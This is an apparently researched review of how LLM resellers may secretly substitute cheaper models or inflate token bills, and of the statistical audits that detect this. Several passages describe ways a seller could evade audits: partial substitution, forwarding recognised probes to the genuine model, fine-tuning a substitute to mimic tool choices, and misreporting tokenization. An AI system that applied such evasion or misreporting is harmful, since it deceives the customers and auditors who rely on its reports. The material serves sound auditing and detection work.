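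Reputation alone is not a reliable safeguard against substitution. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out that well-known carmakers falsified emissions data when the incentive was strong enough. They add that the market for language models increasingly includes small providers with less reputation to lose.

Competition discourages substitution only if customers can compare what they receive. If buyers can see prices but not models, a reseller that funds a 20% discount by serving 22% of its answers from a cheaper model looks like a better deal than an honest one charging list price. The honest reseller must then lose customers, match the discount at a loss, or start substituting too.

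Scarce capacity is another motive for substitution, largely separate from discounts. Fang and colleagues list easier access and regional availability among the reasons to substitute a model, even within the same price tier. Suppose a reseller has used up its quota for Opus and another request arrives. The honest response is an error message, which earns nothing. If the reseller instead answers with GLM-4.7 and charges the discounted price of $0.018, it earns about 1.6 cents and keeps the customer from trying a competitor.

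This matters most for relays that depend on free or stolen accounts. They get genuine answers almost free until the developer bans the accounts, and then they may have none to sell. Such a relay could deliver Opus one day and substitute another model the next. A legitimate router can run short too, but it can return the error or use a fallback that the customer has agreed to.

### Price as a guide to quality

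Paying more doesn't seem to help customers much when they choose among hosts of the same open model. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested competing hosts of six open models through a router, pinning each request to one host. For each combination of model and task, they ranked the hosts by price and compared that ranking with the hosts' accuracy, speed and availability. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that more expensive hosts always scored higher on the measure, and −1 that they always scored lower.

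The median correlation between price and accuracy was +0.05, and between price and availability it was 0.00. Higher prices tended to come with faster responses. The median correlation between price and response time was −0.61, and the correlation was negative in all 21 combinations of model and task.

In smaller tests from the same study, the most expensive host of Llama-3.1-8B charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest, yet every host scored 100% on a simple classification task. On multi-step mathematics, hosts of Llama-3.3-70B scored between 40% and 75%. He and colleagues set a quality floor 5 points below the best host's score for each model and task. The cheapest host fell below this floor in 5 of 18 cases, and the most expensive in 3. Paying the top price was therefore only slightly safer, and it cost 3.67 times as much on average as using the cheapest host.

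The correlation between price and accuracy can be near zero because all hosts are about equally accurate, and random error in the scores also pulls it towards zero. The larger tests used 100 to 150 questions per host, enough to reveal a broken endpoint but not a small loss of accuracy. All requests went through one router from one location. The study also didn't identify why any host scored badly, so the results are not evidence that a host substituted another model. They support only the narrower conclusion that a customer can't infer from a high price that a host is serving the model well.

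*The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) classes AI answers as a credence good, meaning something whose quality the buyer often can't judge even after using it, such as car repairs. The paper argues that buyers who can't certify quality either choose the expensive option by default or buy little. Results from He and colleagues suggest that choosing the expensive option by default is mostly a waste of money in this market.

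Honest sellers also suffer, through what economists call adverse selection. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) explains that buyers who see only average quality pay only for average quality, so the best sellers may leave, the average falls, and the market can unravel. Suppose half the hosts of a model serve it well, at a cost of $1.00 per million tokens, and their answers are worth $1.20 to a buyer. The other half serve a degraded version that costs $0.40 and is worth $0.60. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $0.90. At that price, the good hosts lose 10 cents per million tokens and leave, even though buyers who could identify them would have paid up to $1.20.

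Real markets for models haven't collapsed like this, partly because customers learn something from experience and published tests. Disclosure would help more. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates a market in which poor AI systems carry the same price as good ones, and in its theoretical model, full disclosure of quality solves the problem. A middleman can also do the testing, which *The Graded Kilobyte* predicts would work better than leaving it to scattered buyers. As a rough indication of what such testing is worth, He et al. found that choosing the cheapest available host within 5 points of the best host reduced costs by a median of 50% compared with the most expensive one.

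### Misreported token counts

A seller can also run the right model and inflate the bill. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the seller can report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four. The customer sees the same word and the seller's computing costs don't change, so the extra charge is almost all profit.

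Competition can make this worse. Suppose an honest host charges $10 per million tokens, and a dishonest competitor advertises $8 for the same model but overstates its token counts by 25%. Both earn the same amount per answer, but the dishonest host looks 20% cheaper and attracts more customers.

One possible defence is to make sellers reveal the probability the model gave each token, which would expose an implausible split. Many services use top-p sampling, which allows only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of $p$. If a reported token falls outside that set, the model can't have produced it. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that passes this check is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But the seller doesn't need the longest split. The researchers' simple algorithm splits a few tokens, checks whether the result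 is plausible, and reports the true count if it isn't.

In a test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, at a temperature of 1.3, the scheme let a seller overcharge by up to 11.2% with $p$ at 0.99, 1.8% at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90. The scheme worked only at temperatures above 1, which people use mainly for creative writing, so the 11.2% is closer to a worst case than a typical one. But a seller who reveals no probabilities doesn't have to pass the check.

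Their remedy is to charge by the character. They prove that, among pricing schemes that add up a price for each token, only those based solely on the characters remove the incentive to misreport how the text was split. "Damascus" has eight characters however the seller divides it. To keep its average profit margin, a seller would multiply its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. At $25 per million tokens and an average of 0.25 tokens per character, it would charge $6.25 per million characters.

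The seller's margin would then vary from answer to answer. In tests with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the seller made a profit on 92–94% of answers. The losses came from text with few characters per token, which was often in languages other than English. A seller might respond by charging more for those languages or being less willing to serve them.

Charging by the character leaves other ways to inflate a bill. The seller can make the model wordier, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge, and a customer can't count the characters in reasoning that the seller hides. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) studies services that work through a problem several times and combine the results. A seller can generate more attempts than the problem needs and reorder them so that each one seems necessary. The reported sequence is statistically indistinguishable from an honest one, so even the most powerful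 audit can't reliably detect the overcharge. Some inflation may be unintentional. Qian notes that relays that keep switching accounts lose the cached text of a conversation, so their customers pay full price for it again.

### Paying for results

Charging by the character does nothing to prevent model substitution, because the cheaper model still costs less to run. Saig and colleagues propose paying for the quality of the answer instead. Suppose a programming task comes with automatic tests, and the customer pays $t$ for each answer that passes and nothing for one that fails. The genuine model passes with probability $q_G$ and the substitute with probability $q_S$. The seller does at least as well with the genuine model when

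$$t \geq \frac{c_G - c_S}{q_G - q_S}$$

If Opus passes 90% of the time and GLM-4.7 passes 70%, then at the two models' costs in the earlier example, the customer has to pay at least 10.4 cents per passing answer. That averages 9.3 cents per request, about four times the list price of Opus. If GLM-4.7 passed only 40% of the time, the average would fall to 3.7 cents. The contract is therefore most expensive when the two models perform almost equally well, which is also when substitution harms the customer least.

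Tasks without a clear pass or fail need a different scale. For conversations graded by another language model, Saig and colleagues found that the best simple contract had three levels: nothing for a poor answer, a fixed payment for an ordinary one, and more for an exceptional one. Both sides would have to trust the grader. A customer who wanted to pay by results would also have to find a seller willing to negotiate, and Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that sellers currently set the terms on their own.

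## Which tests can show from text alone that another model is answering?

Full substitution saves a seller the most money but is the easiest kind to detect. Every answer the auditor collects comes from the wrong model, so a few hundred requests can provide strong evidence, often for less than a dollar.

Auditors who have only the endpoint's answers can use two kinds of test. Comparison tests collect answers from the endpoint and from a reference that the auditor trusts to run the genuine model, then check whether both sets could plausibly come from the same distribution. Fingerprint tests look for patterns that distinguish one known model from others. Comparison tests can detect a substitute that nobody has studied before, but they can't identify it. Fingerprint tests sometimes can, if somebody has already recorded that model's pattern.

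Both approaches can flag an honest endpoint or miss one that substitutes another model. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a test flags an honest endpoint, and power is the probability that it detects a substitution. An auditor usually fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% or 1%, then looks for the test with the most power for a given number of requests.

### Comparing samples: Model Equality Testing

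An auditor can send the same 25 prompts to an endpoint and to a reference copy of the advertised model, and collect ten answers to each prompt from both. If the endpoint serves the advertised model, both sets of 250 answers are samples from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this idea into a two-sample hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint's distribution $Q$ equals the reference's distribution $P$ for the prompts in the audit. The test rejects this hypothesis and flags the endpoint when the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

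The test needs a measure of partial similarity between answers, known as a kernel. Counting identical answers doesn't work, because two samples from the same model may have none in common. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, for example, allows more than $10^{255}$ different answers of 50 tokens. Of the kernels Gao and colleagues tried, the best one counts the positions where two answers have the same character, so "cat" and "car" score 2, and "cat" and "dog" score 0.

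The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) turns these scores into a distance between the two samples:

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Here $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two reference answers to the same prompt, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ is the average between two endpoint answers, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average between a reference answer and an endpoint answer. If the distributions are the same, answers from different sources are about as similar as answers from the same source, and the distance is close to zero.

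Suppose the reference answers "cat" and "car", while the endpoint answers "dog" and "dot". The average similarity within each set is 2. Between the sets it is 0.25, because only one of the four pairs ("cat" and "dot") shares a letter in the same position. The distance is $2 + 2 - 2 \times 0.25 = 3.5$.

To judge whether 3.5 is large, the auditor can use a permutation test, which involves shuffling all the answers together, dealing them into two new piles and recalculating the distance. If the endpoint serves the advertised model, the real split should look like any other. The other two ways to divide these four words give distances of −2.5 and −1, so the real split has the largest distance. This is very weak evidence, because with only four words an endpoint serving the advertised model would produce the largest distance about a third of the time. With 250 answers on each side, the auditor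 can shuffle 1,000 times and flag the endpoint if its distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. If extra reference answers are cheap, the auditor can instead find the threshold by comparing the reference with itself many times.

Gao and colleagues tried this on 13 models, with ten answers per prompt. The test had 100% power to detect every swap outside the Llama family. Within that family its power was lower, at 75% for telling Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B and 76% for telling Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B. This weakness matters because a smaller model from the same family is a tempting substitute. More answers per prompt would presumably raise the test's power.

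### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints from nine companies, covering four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the weights Meta published. Because both 32-bit and 16-bit copies were commonly accepted, they tested each endpoint against both and counted it as different only if it failed both comparisons. The most expensive test cost $0.93.

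Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity failed on all four models, Amazon on three, Groq on two, and Fireworks and Replicate on one each. Every endpoint they tested at Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed. (Liang co-founded Together, as the paper discloses.)

The failures don't establish that any company used a different model. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its outputs suggest less random sampling, which a lower temperature would produce even with the right weights. The paper prints three of Perplexity's continuations of a passage about a book of interviews, and all three give the same publisher and year, while the reference's continuations vary.

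The results are also out of date. Anyscale closed its endpoints in August 2024, and the audit does not show what the other companies serve today.

Model Equality Testing needs only text from the audited service and from a reference model. An auditor can therefore use it on a closed model, with the developer's own API as the reference.

A model can pass the test and still differ from the advertised one, because the kernel treats each position separately and misses differences in how the positions combine. Suppose one model answers "hot tea" or "icy mud" equally often, and another answers "hot mud" or "icy tea" equally often. The mix of letters at each position is identical, so the true distance is zero and no number of answers would reveal the difference. Real models are unlikely to differ so neatly, and a pass is more likely to mislead because the sample was small or the prompts were unlike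 the customer's. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test to back up a fingerprint, cautions that a pass doesn't certify that the provider serves the advertised model, because the test covers only the samples the auditor collected.

### Ranking each answer: the rank-based uniformity test

Comparing answers position by position can also make a trivial difference look large. Hugging Face's API left out the space at the start of each answer from Mistral-7B, which moved every later character one place to the left, and the MMD test flagged the endpoint in every trial. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to the missing space. With the space restored, the test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

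Their own test measures how typical each answer would be for the genuine model. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the endpoint and generates 100 with a local copy of the model. At each step of an answer, the local copy gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens are ranked from most probable (rank 1) to least. An answer's score is the average natural logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If four tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3 and 2, the score is $(0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0.69)/4 \approx 0.45$. Answers with many tokens that the genuine model would rarely choose score higher.

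The auditor then finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 local scores, breaking ties at random. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere. Over 100 prompts, the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

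Here $n$ is the number of prompts and $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest percentile. With four prompts, percentiles of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are almost perfectly evenly spread and give a statistic of about 0.02. Percentiles of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 give 0.87, well above the usual 5% threshold of roughly 0.46. A substitute might produce the second pattern by repeatedly choosing words that are unusual for the advertised model.

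The auditor needs local weights because scoring requires the rank of every token in the endpoint's answer, including tokens far down the list. OpenAI's API, for example, returns only the top 20. The test also uses 10,000 reference answers, which are much cheaper to generate on your own hardware than to buy. It therefore works for open models but can't check a reseller of Claude or GPT.

In return, the auditor sends the endpoint only 100 ordinary questions, once each. Zhu and colleagues took the questions from real ChatGPT conversations, so a seller would struggle to tell the audit from normal traffic. A seller could more easily spot a test that asks the model ten times to continue the same Wikipedia passage.

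Zhu and colleagues also tried swaps among five small open models. Their test detected these swaps more reliably than the MMD test with the same number of API calls, but they averaged its power over different routing fractions and did not report full substitution separately.

Passing the test doesn't show that the host runs the model at full precision. Both the test and the alternatives almost never detected 8-bit copies of Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B. The researchers also didn't test it against a seller who knows the method and uses the genuine model to answer the prompts most likely to reveal a substitute.

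### Comparing actions: AgentProv

Text comparisons are harder with agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks by calling tools. When the model calls a tool, some services return only the structured call and drop any text around it. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares which tools the models choose.

Each of the 20 templates offers several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar event, along with a request that doesn't favour any of them. Models consistently prefer certain tools, apparently because of their training. The auditor sends each template 50 times to the reference and 50 times to the endpoint. The tools appear in random order and have descriptions of similar length, so that neither order nor length influences the choice. A reply with no tool call, or with a malformed one, counts as a separate outcome.

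Suppose a template offers Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The reference chooses them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, while the endpoint chooses them 40%, 50% and 10%. The squared differences sum to $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 + 0^2 = 0.18$. The full statistic adds these sums over all 20 templates and multiplies the total by a constant. It is another version of the MMD, with a kernel that equals 1 if two replies to the same template give the same tool and 0 otherwise. The threshold again comes from shuffling, this time within each template.

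The main experiment used 36 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, which form 630 pairs. AgentProv and Model Equality Testing both flagged all 630 pairs and raised no false alarms when they compared each model with itself. The rank-based test also flagged every pair but raised false alarms in two of the 36 self-comparisons.

AgentProv has no advantage when the auditor can read full answers and the settings match. The reasons to use it are that some services return little text and that hidden system prompts change a model's wording more than its choice of tools. It also works with closed models. On answers collected from nine OpenAI models through the official API, it told all 36 pairs apart and did not flag any model as different from itself.

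An audit takes 1,000 requests and typically costs less than $1. Cutting the templates to ten halves the requests, and in the main experiment that version missed only one of the 630 pairs. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model to supply the reference tool calls, on their own machine or through the developer's API.

A pass is evidence only about tool choices, which a seller can train a substitute to imitate. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on the tool calls that Qwen2.5-7B made in 48 templates. The imitation passed on those templates but failed on 12 new ones (p = 0.013, meaning that an honest endpoint would look at least this different only 1.3% of the time). Auditors should therefore keep some templates private, because a pass on a published set is weaker evidence.

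### Naming the model: LLMmap

Models also differ in style, which a trained classifier can often recognise. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier identified the source of a text with about 98% accuracy when the models were unrelated, and about 80% when they were different sizes from one series. In their own experiments, similar classifiers did no better than chance at telling models from their 8-bit copies.

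*LLMmap* gets comparable accuracy with only eight questions. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) designed it for security testers who want to know which model an application uses. They looked for probes (prompts sent to test an endpoint) that draw different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts and temperatures. From about 50 candidates, they selected the eight that worked best together.

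Some probes ask the model about itself. The answers are unreliable, but a consistent mistake can still identify a model. For example, Phi-3-mini wrongly identifies itself as GPT-4, while the Phi-3-medium models correctly answer "Phi". Other candidate probes used ethical questions, sentences that mix several languages, or harmful requests, which each model refuses in its own way.

LLMmap converts each of eight questions and its answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combines the lists. The researchers trained this network on 75 simulated applications for each of 42 models, varying the instructions and settings. The version that picks from the 42 models was right 95.3% of the time on applications with instructions it hadn't seen, and about 90% of the time with only three questions.

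A second version turns the eight answers into a signature of 384 numbers and finds the closest signature in a database, with 91% accuracy. This version is more useful in a changing market because anyone can add a new model to the database without retraining the network. Accuracy fell to 81% for models that the network was not trained on.

At audit time, LLMmap needs only eight text answers and a stored signature for the advertised model, with no reference model, so it requires far fewer resources than the other tests. But an error rate that a security tester can tolerate is a problem for an auditor, because naming the wrong model means accusing an honest seller. When Fang and colleagues added 16 commercial models to the database and checked each against itself, LLMmap named a different model for 5 of the 16. Model Equality Testing raised one false alarm in 16. Fang and colleagues were promoting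 a rival test and had to adapt LLMmap for this use, so the comparison may slightly understate its accuracy. Still, LLMmap only returns the closest match and doesn't calculate how often an honest endpoint would fail.

A pass means that the advertised model's recorded signature was the closest match, so the service may still be running a closely related model. LLMmap's accuracy was unusually low for Llama-3-70B, mostly because it confused the model with fine-tuned versions such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises LLMmap and similar tests for recording each model in only one configuration. As a result, a modified copy can pass because the advertised model is still its closest match, while a variant the developer authorised may match another model and fail. LLMmap's eight questions are also public, so a seller can recognise them and forward them to the genuine model.

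Other fingerprints use the random numbers a model generates (Zhang and colleagues) or the distribution of its one-word answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao (2026) first compares an endpoint with a trusted reference, then uses recorded fingerprints to identify any substitute.

### Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting

Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF), from Fang and colleagues, has the strongest published results against full substitution. Its fingerprint records which facts the advertised model gets right and which it reliably gets wrong. KBF fingerprints only that model, so it reports whether the model answering is the same or different but doesn't identify the substitute.

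KBF relies on questions of intermediate difficulty, at the edge of a model's knowledge. The model keeps giving the same answer to such a question, while other models often give a different one. Easier questions, such as the boiling point of water, can't tell models apart because nearly all of them answer correctly. If a fact is too obscure, the model's answer is a guess that changes each time.

Fang and colleagues tested four models on facts of varying obscurity. On common facts, other models matched the reference model's answers 78–96% of the time. On very obscure facts, the reference model matched its own earlier answers only 39–45% of the time. On facts at the edge of the reference model's knowledge, it repeated its earlier answers 84–93% of the time, while other models matched them 44–79% of the time.

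To generate probes, the auditor asks the reference model for obscure numerical facts in 15 areas, including chemistry, biology, astronomy and programming. Software removes duplicates and impossible values, then turns each fact into a sentence with a blank, such as "The boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane at 1 atm is __ °C." GPT-5.4's stored answer is 126. Each area has its own rule for what counts as the same answer. Boiling points can differ by 3 °C and drug half-lives by 10%, but a chromosome count has to match exactly.

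Most candidate questions must then pass two screens. First, a small, cheap model, normally Qwen3.5-9B, answers the question, and the auditor drops the question if that answer matches the reference model's. The auditor then asks the reference model again, including at a temperature of 0.7, and keeps the question only if all the reference model's answers agree.

Neither screen checks whether the answer is correct, so if a plant has 38 chromosomes but the reference model outputs 36 every time, the auditor stores 36. This may be an especially good probe, because a model that answers correctly won't match the stored answer, and one that answers incorrectly may give a different wrong number.

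Both screens greatly improved detection in simulated audits with 200 probes. The full method distinguished Claude Sonnet 4.6 from GPT-5.4's fingerprint in 99 of 100 trials, but in only 49 without the stability screen. Removing the cheap-model screen reduced detection of DeepSeek-V3.2 served under the name Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 95 trials to 38.

### One KBF decision, step by step

Even the genuine model doesn't always repeat its stored answers, so the auditor has to measure how often its answers change. If the auditor sends all 200 probes to the reference model again and 6 answers differ from the stored ones, the self-disagreement rate is 3%.

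The auditor can't simply use 3% as the limit, because the reference may have been lucky on that run. KBF instead uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For $k$ disagreements in $n$ answers, the 99% bound $p_0$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_0^{\,j}(1-p_0)^{n-j} = 0.01$$

With $k = 6$ and $n = 200$, this gives $p_0 \approx 7.1\%$. If the reference's true rate of self-disagreement were higher, there would have been less than a 1% chance of seeing six or fewer self-disagreements.

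The auditor now asks the suspect endpoint the same questions and counts the mismatches, leaving out any answers the software can't read. Finally, if all 200 answers are readable, the auditor calculates the probability that an endpoint with a true mismatch rate of 7.1% would produce at least as many mismatches as the suspect endpoint did. KBF flags the endpoint if this probability is below 5%.

| Mismatches out of 200 | Probability of at least this many at a 7.1% rate | Decision |
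|---|---|---|
| 12 (6%) | 77% | Pass |
| 20 (10%) | 8.0% | Pass |
| 21 (10.5%) | 4.9% | Flag |
| 30 (15%) | 0.01% | Flag |

An endpoint can therefore disagree with the stored answers three times as often as the reference did and still pass. This margin protects honest sellers, and it reduces the test's power only slightly when a substitute disagrees with a third or half of the stored answers. More probes tighten the bound. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had 681 probes, while GPT-4.1-nano had only 109 and disagreed with itself more often, which raised its bound to 15.3%.

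The calculation assumes that mismatches are independent. However, the software sends ten questions per request, so one bad response could affect several answers at once, which makes the exact probabilities somewhat uncertain. The conclusion from 30 mismatches would hold even if mismatches were moderately correlated, but the conclusion from 21 might not.

### How well KBF works

Fang and colleagues tested KBF on 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families. They counted a substitution as economically relevant if the substitute was in the same price tier as the advertised model or a cheaper one. KBF flagged all 155 such substitutions, including 12 within a single family, a kind of swap that Model Equality Testing had struggled to detect among Llama models. KBF raised no false alarms when they tested each endpoint against its own fingerprint.

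Tests in September 2026 used new fingerprints for 28 endpoints, including 13 newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and again produced no false alarms. Including the earlier tests, there were no false alarms in 44 tests where the model had not been swapped. If the tests were independent, this result would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6.6%. The September tests compared each endpoint only with itself, so they did not test whether the method detects a swapped model. Its perfect detection record covers only the older set of models.

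Testing Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.24 at March 2026 prices, the most for any model in the original set. Testing GPT-6 Astra cost $0.67 in September. Building the fingerprints costs extra, but auditors can reuse them. Fang and colleagues built six in May for $7.07. In the previous section's example, one request to Opus cost 2.25 cents, so testing Opus costs about as much as 11 ordinary requests. A company that spends thousands of dollars a month through a reseller could easily afford to test every day.

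To build a fingerprint, the auditor needs access to the developer's official API or another source they trust. After that, they need only text from the suspect endpoint. The fingerprint has to match the current version of the model. When Fang and colleagues rechecked 11 endpoints after six months, GLM-5's rate of disagreement with its stored answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

A pass is weak evidence that a host uses full precision. KBF tested nine hosts that ran GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek-V3.2 with 8-bit or 4-bit weights and passed them all. That suits an auditor who considers an 8-bit copy the same model, but a customer who paid for full precision needs another test.

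KBF is also less reliable when the substitute is stronger than the advertised model. Fang and colleagues tried 85 such substitutions, and KBF missed 13, ten of them with GPT-4.1-nano as the advertised model. Stronger models can recall many of the facts at the edge of a weak model's knowledge, so they often give the same answers. Few sellers have a reason to substitute a stronger model, but a researcher who needs results from one particular model would still want to know.

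A seller who recognises the test questions can forward them to the genuine model and pass. Hundreds of fill-in-the-blank questions about boiling points don't look much like normal customer traffic. When a cheap model rewrote the questions in natural language and the auditor sent them one at a time, KBF still detected all ten substitutions, with no false alarms in five honest comparisons. An auditor can also generate new questions for each customer and keep them private.

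### What the tests require

The choice of test depends first on what reference the auditor can get.

| Test | Reference needed | Sent to the endpoint in a typical audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text answers from a trusted copy | 250 requests |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The weights, on the auditor's own hardware | 100 requests |
| AgentProv | Tool calls from a trusted copy | 1,000 requests |
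| LLMmap | A stored signature of the advertised model | 8 requests |
| KBF | Stored answers from a trusted copy | 105–681 questions, ten per request |

KBF looks like the best choice for auditing a reseller of a closed model, though most of the evidence for it comes from its inventors. For an open model, an auditor with suitable hardware can use the rank-based test, which is harder for a seller to recognise. If a service fails a test, it would be sensible to run a second one that uses a different kind of evidence, as *Real Money, Fake Models* did, before accusing anyone.

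All five tests normally start from fresh prompts, so passing them is weak evidence about which model answers in long conversations. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) warns that a relay could hide a swap by changing models late in a conversation and leaving the advertised model's earlier answers in the history. The paper's own test compares the endpoint with the official model on the same history, which requires paying for more official calls.

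A test based on short factual answers could also easily miss a seller who runs the advertised model but shortens its reasoning. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and proposes a test for reasoning effort that doesn't need a reference.

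## How many queries does it take to catch a seller who substitutes only sometimes?

A seller who fears an audit can use the cheaper model for only some answers. In 2025, Cai and colleagues argued that this defeats tests that rely on text. The smaller the share of requests the seller sends at random to the cheaper model, the more the answers as a whole look like the advertised model's. The seller could also lower that share whenever the traffic looks like an audit. They concluded that no software-based test then available was reliable against a determined seller.

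### The experiments behind the argument

Direct evidence comes from Model Equality Testing, which compares two sets of answers character by character. Cai and colleagues took answers from Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B and replaced a share of them with answers from 8-bit copies of the same models. They used 25 Wikipedia passages as prompts and ran each comparison 100 times. With 20% of the answers replaced, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it falsely flagged an honest seller. On smaller models, its detection rate was usually near 5% even when the 8-bit copy gave every answer.

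Other text tests failed even without any mixing. The team's classifiers couldn't tell original models from quantized copies, and models asked directly about their size or precision answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

Benchmark scores can reveal a switch to a much smaller model, but the drop is much smaller when the seller switches only sometimes. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and Llama-3-8B scored 62.8%. A seller who used the smaller model for 10% of answers would therefore score about 76.7%, and could blame the drop on an undisclosed temperature setting.

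The mixing experiment covers an especially hard case, since the substitute was an 8-bit copy that some auditors would accept as the advertised model. The experiment doesn't show whether an auditor could detect an unrelated, much cheaper model that supplied 20% of the answers. That depends on how unusual the substitute's answers are, and on whether the test examines answers one by one or averages them.

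### When the substitute gives itself away

In the mixture introduced earlier, $Q_\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R$, the substitute $R$ answers a share $\epsilon$ of requests in place of the advertised model $P$. Suppose the substitute often gives a kind of answer that the advertised model almost never gives. Zhang and colleagues call such an answer a tell.

If a fraction $q$ of the substitute's answers are tells, each request has a probability of at least $\epsilon q$ of returning one. The probability that $m$ requests return none is at most $(1-\epsilon q)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon q m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$, the chance of a miss that the auditor will accept, gives

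$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $q = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the auditor needs $3.0/0.05 = 60$ requests. Halving the substitute's share only doubles the number of requests needed.

This rule flags an endpoint after a single tell, so the advertised model must almost never produce one. If each of its answers contains a tell with probability $\alpha_1$, the false-alarm rate over $m$ requests is at most $m\alpha_1$. To keep this bound below 5% over 60 requests, $\alpha_1$ must be below about 0.08%, or one answer in 1,200.

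Checking that $\alpha_1$ is this low takes far more requests than the audit itself. Even if the reference produced no tells, the auditor would need about 3,600 of its answers to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.08%. The auditor can reuse those answers for every seller of the same model, as long as the model doesn't change.

### When the models give similar answers

Two models may give the same kinds of answers in different proportions. No single answer is then strong evidence, so the auditor has to count how often each kind appears. Suppose the advertised model gives a certain kind of answer 20% of the time and the substitute gives it 60% of the time. If the substitute answers 10% of requests, the overall rate rises from 20% to only 24%.

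Over $m$ requests, the substitute adds about $0.04m$ answers of this kind, while the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $0.4\sqrt{m}$. If the seller halves $\epsilon$, the excess halves too, and the auditor needs four times as many requests to make it stand out equally well. The general formula is

$$m \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\delta})^2}{\epsilon^2 \chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{(R(y)-P(y))^2}{P(y)}$$

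Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, and each $z$ is the number of standard deviations corresponding to an error rate (1.645 for 5%). The chi-squared distance $\chi^2$ measures how far the two models' proportions differ, with extra weight on answers that the advertised model rarely gives. In the example, $\chi^2 = 0.4^2/0.2 + 0.4^2/0.8 = 1$, so with both error rates at 5% the auditor needs about $10.8/0.01 = 1{,}080$ requests. Over that many requests, an honest endpoint would give about 216 telltale answers and the substituting one about 260.

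| Share of requests the substitute answers | Requests needed if half its answers are tells | Requests needed if $\chi^2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 120 |
| 22% (the break-even share for the 20% discount earlier) | 28 | 220 |
| 10% | 60 | 1,080 |
| 5% | 120 | 4,330 |
| 1% | 600 | 108,000 |

A seller who cuts the share of substituted responses from 20% to 5% gives up three-quarters of the gain from substitution. The auditor then needs 4 times as many queries in the first case and 16 times as many in the second.

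The squared law also explains why Model Equality Testing did so badly on mixtures. The mixture differs from $P$ by $\epsilon(R-P)$, and the test's distance depends on the square of this difference. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the distance is only 4% of its value under full substitution, while the random variation stays about the same. Benchmark scores follow the squared law too. Detecting the drop from 78.2% to 76.6% would take about 8,000 questions, if each counts as an independent draw.

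Real pairs of models don't always fit one law or the other. The number of queries needed depends on how quickly the substitute's telltale answers disappear as the auditor demands rarer ones. Zhang and colleagues note that at ordinary temperatures any model can in principle produce any string, so the law that requires fewer queries probably can't hold for arbitrarily small shares. They treat the relationship between share and query count as something to measure for each pair. The mixture is the statistician Peter Huber's 1964 model of contaminated data.

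### How IRIS works

IRIS, the test that Zhang and colleagues built around these laws, prompts an endpoint for random numbers or strings. One probe requests 16 random zeros and ones, and another requests eight random digits. Language models are bad at producing random output, and their biases differ from model to model. When set to minimal reasoning effort, the open model gpt-oss-120b started 41% of its digit strings with 274, compared with the 0.1% expected from a fair source.

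The auditor first collects labelled answers from the reference and from a library of possible substitutes. Software turns each answer into 179 numbers, including how often each symbol appears, which symbols follow which, and how long the runs are. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then learns to estimate the probability that each model wrote a given answer. The score of an answer $y$ is

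$$s(y) = -\ln \hat{P}(\text{advertised model} \mid y)$$

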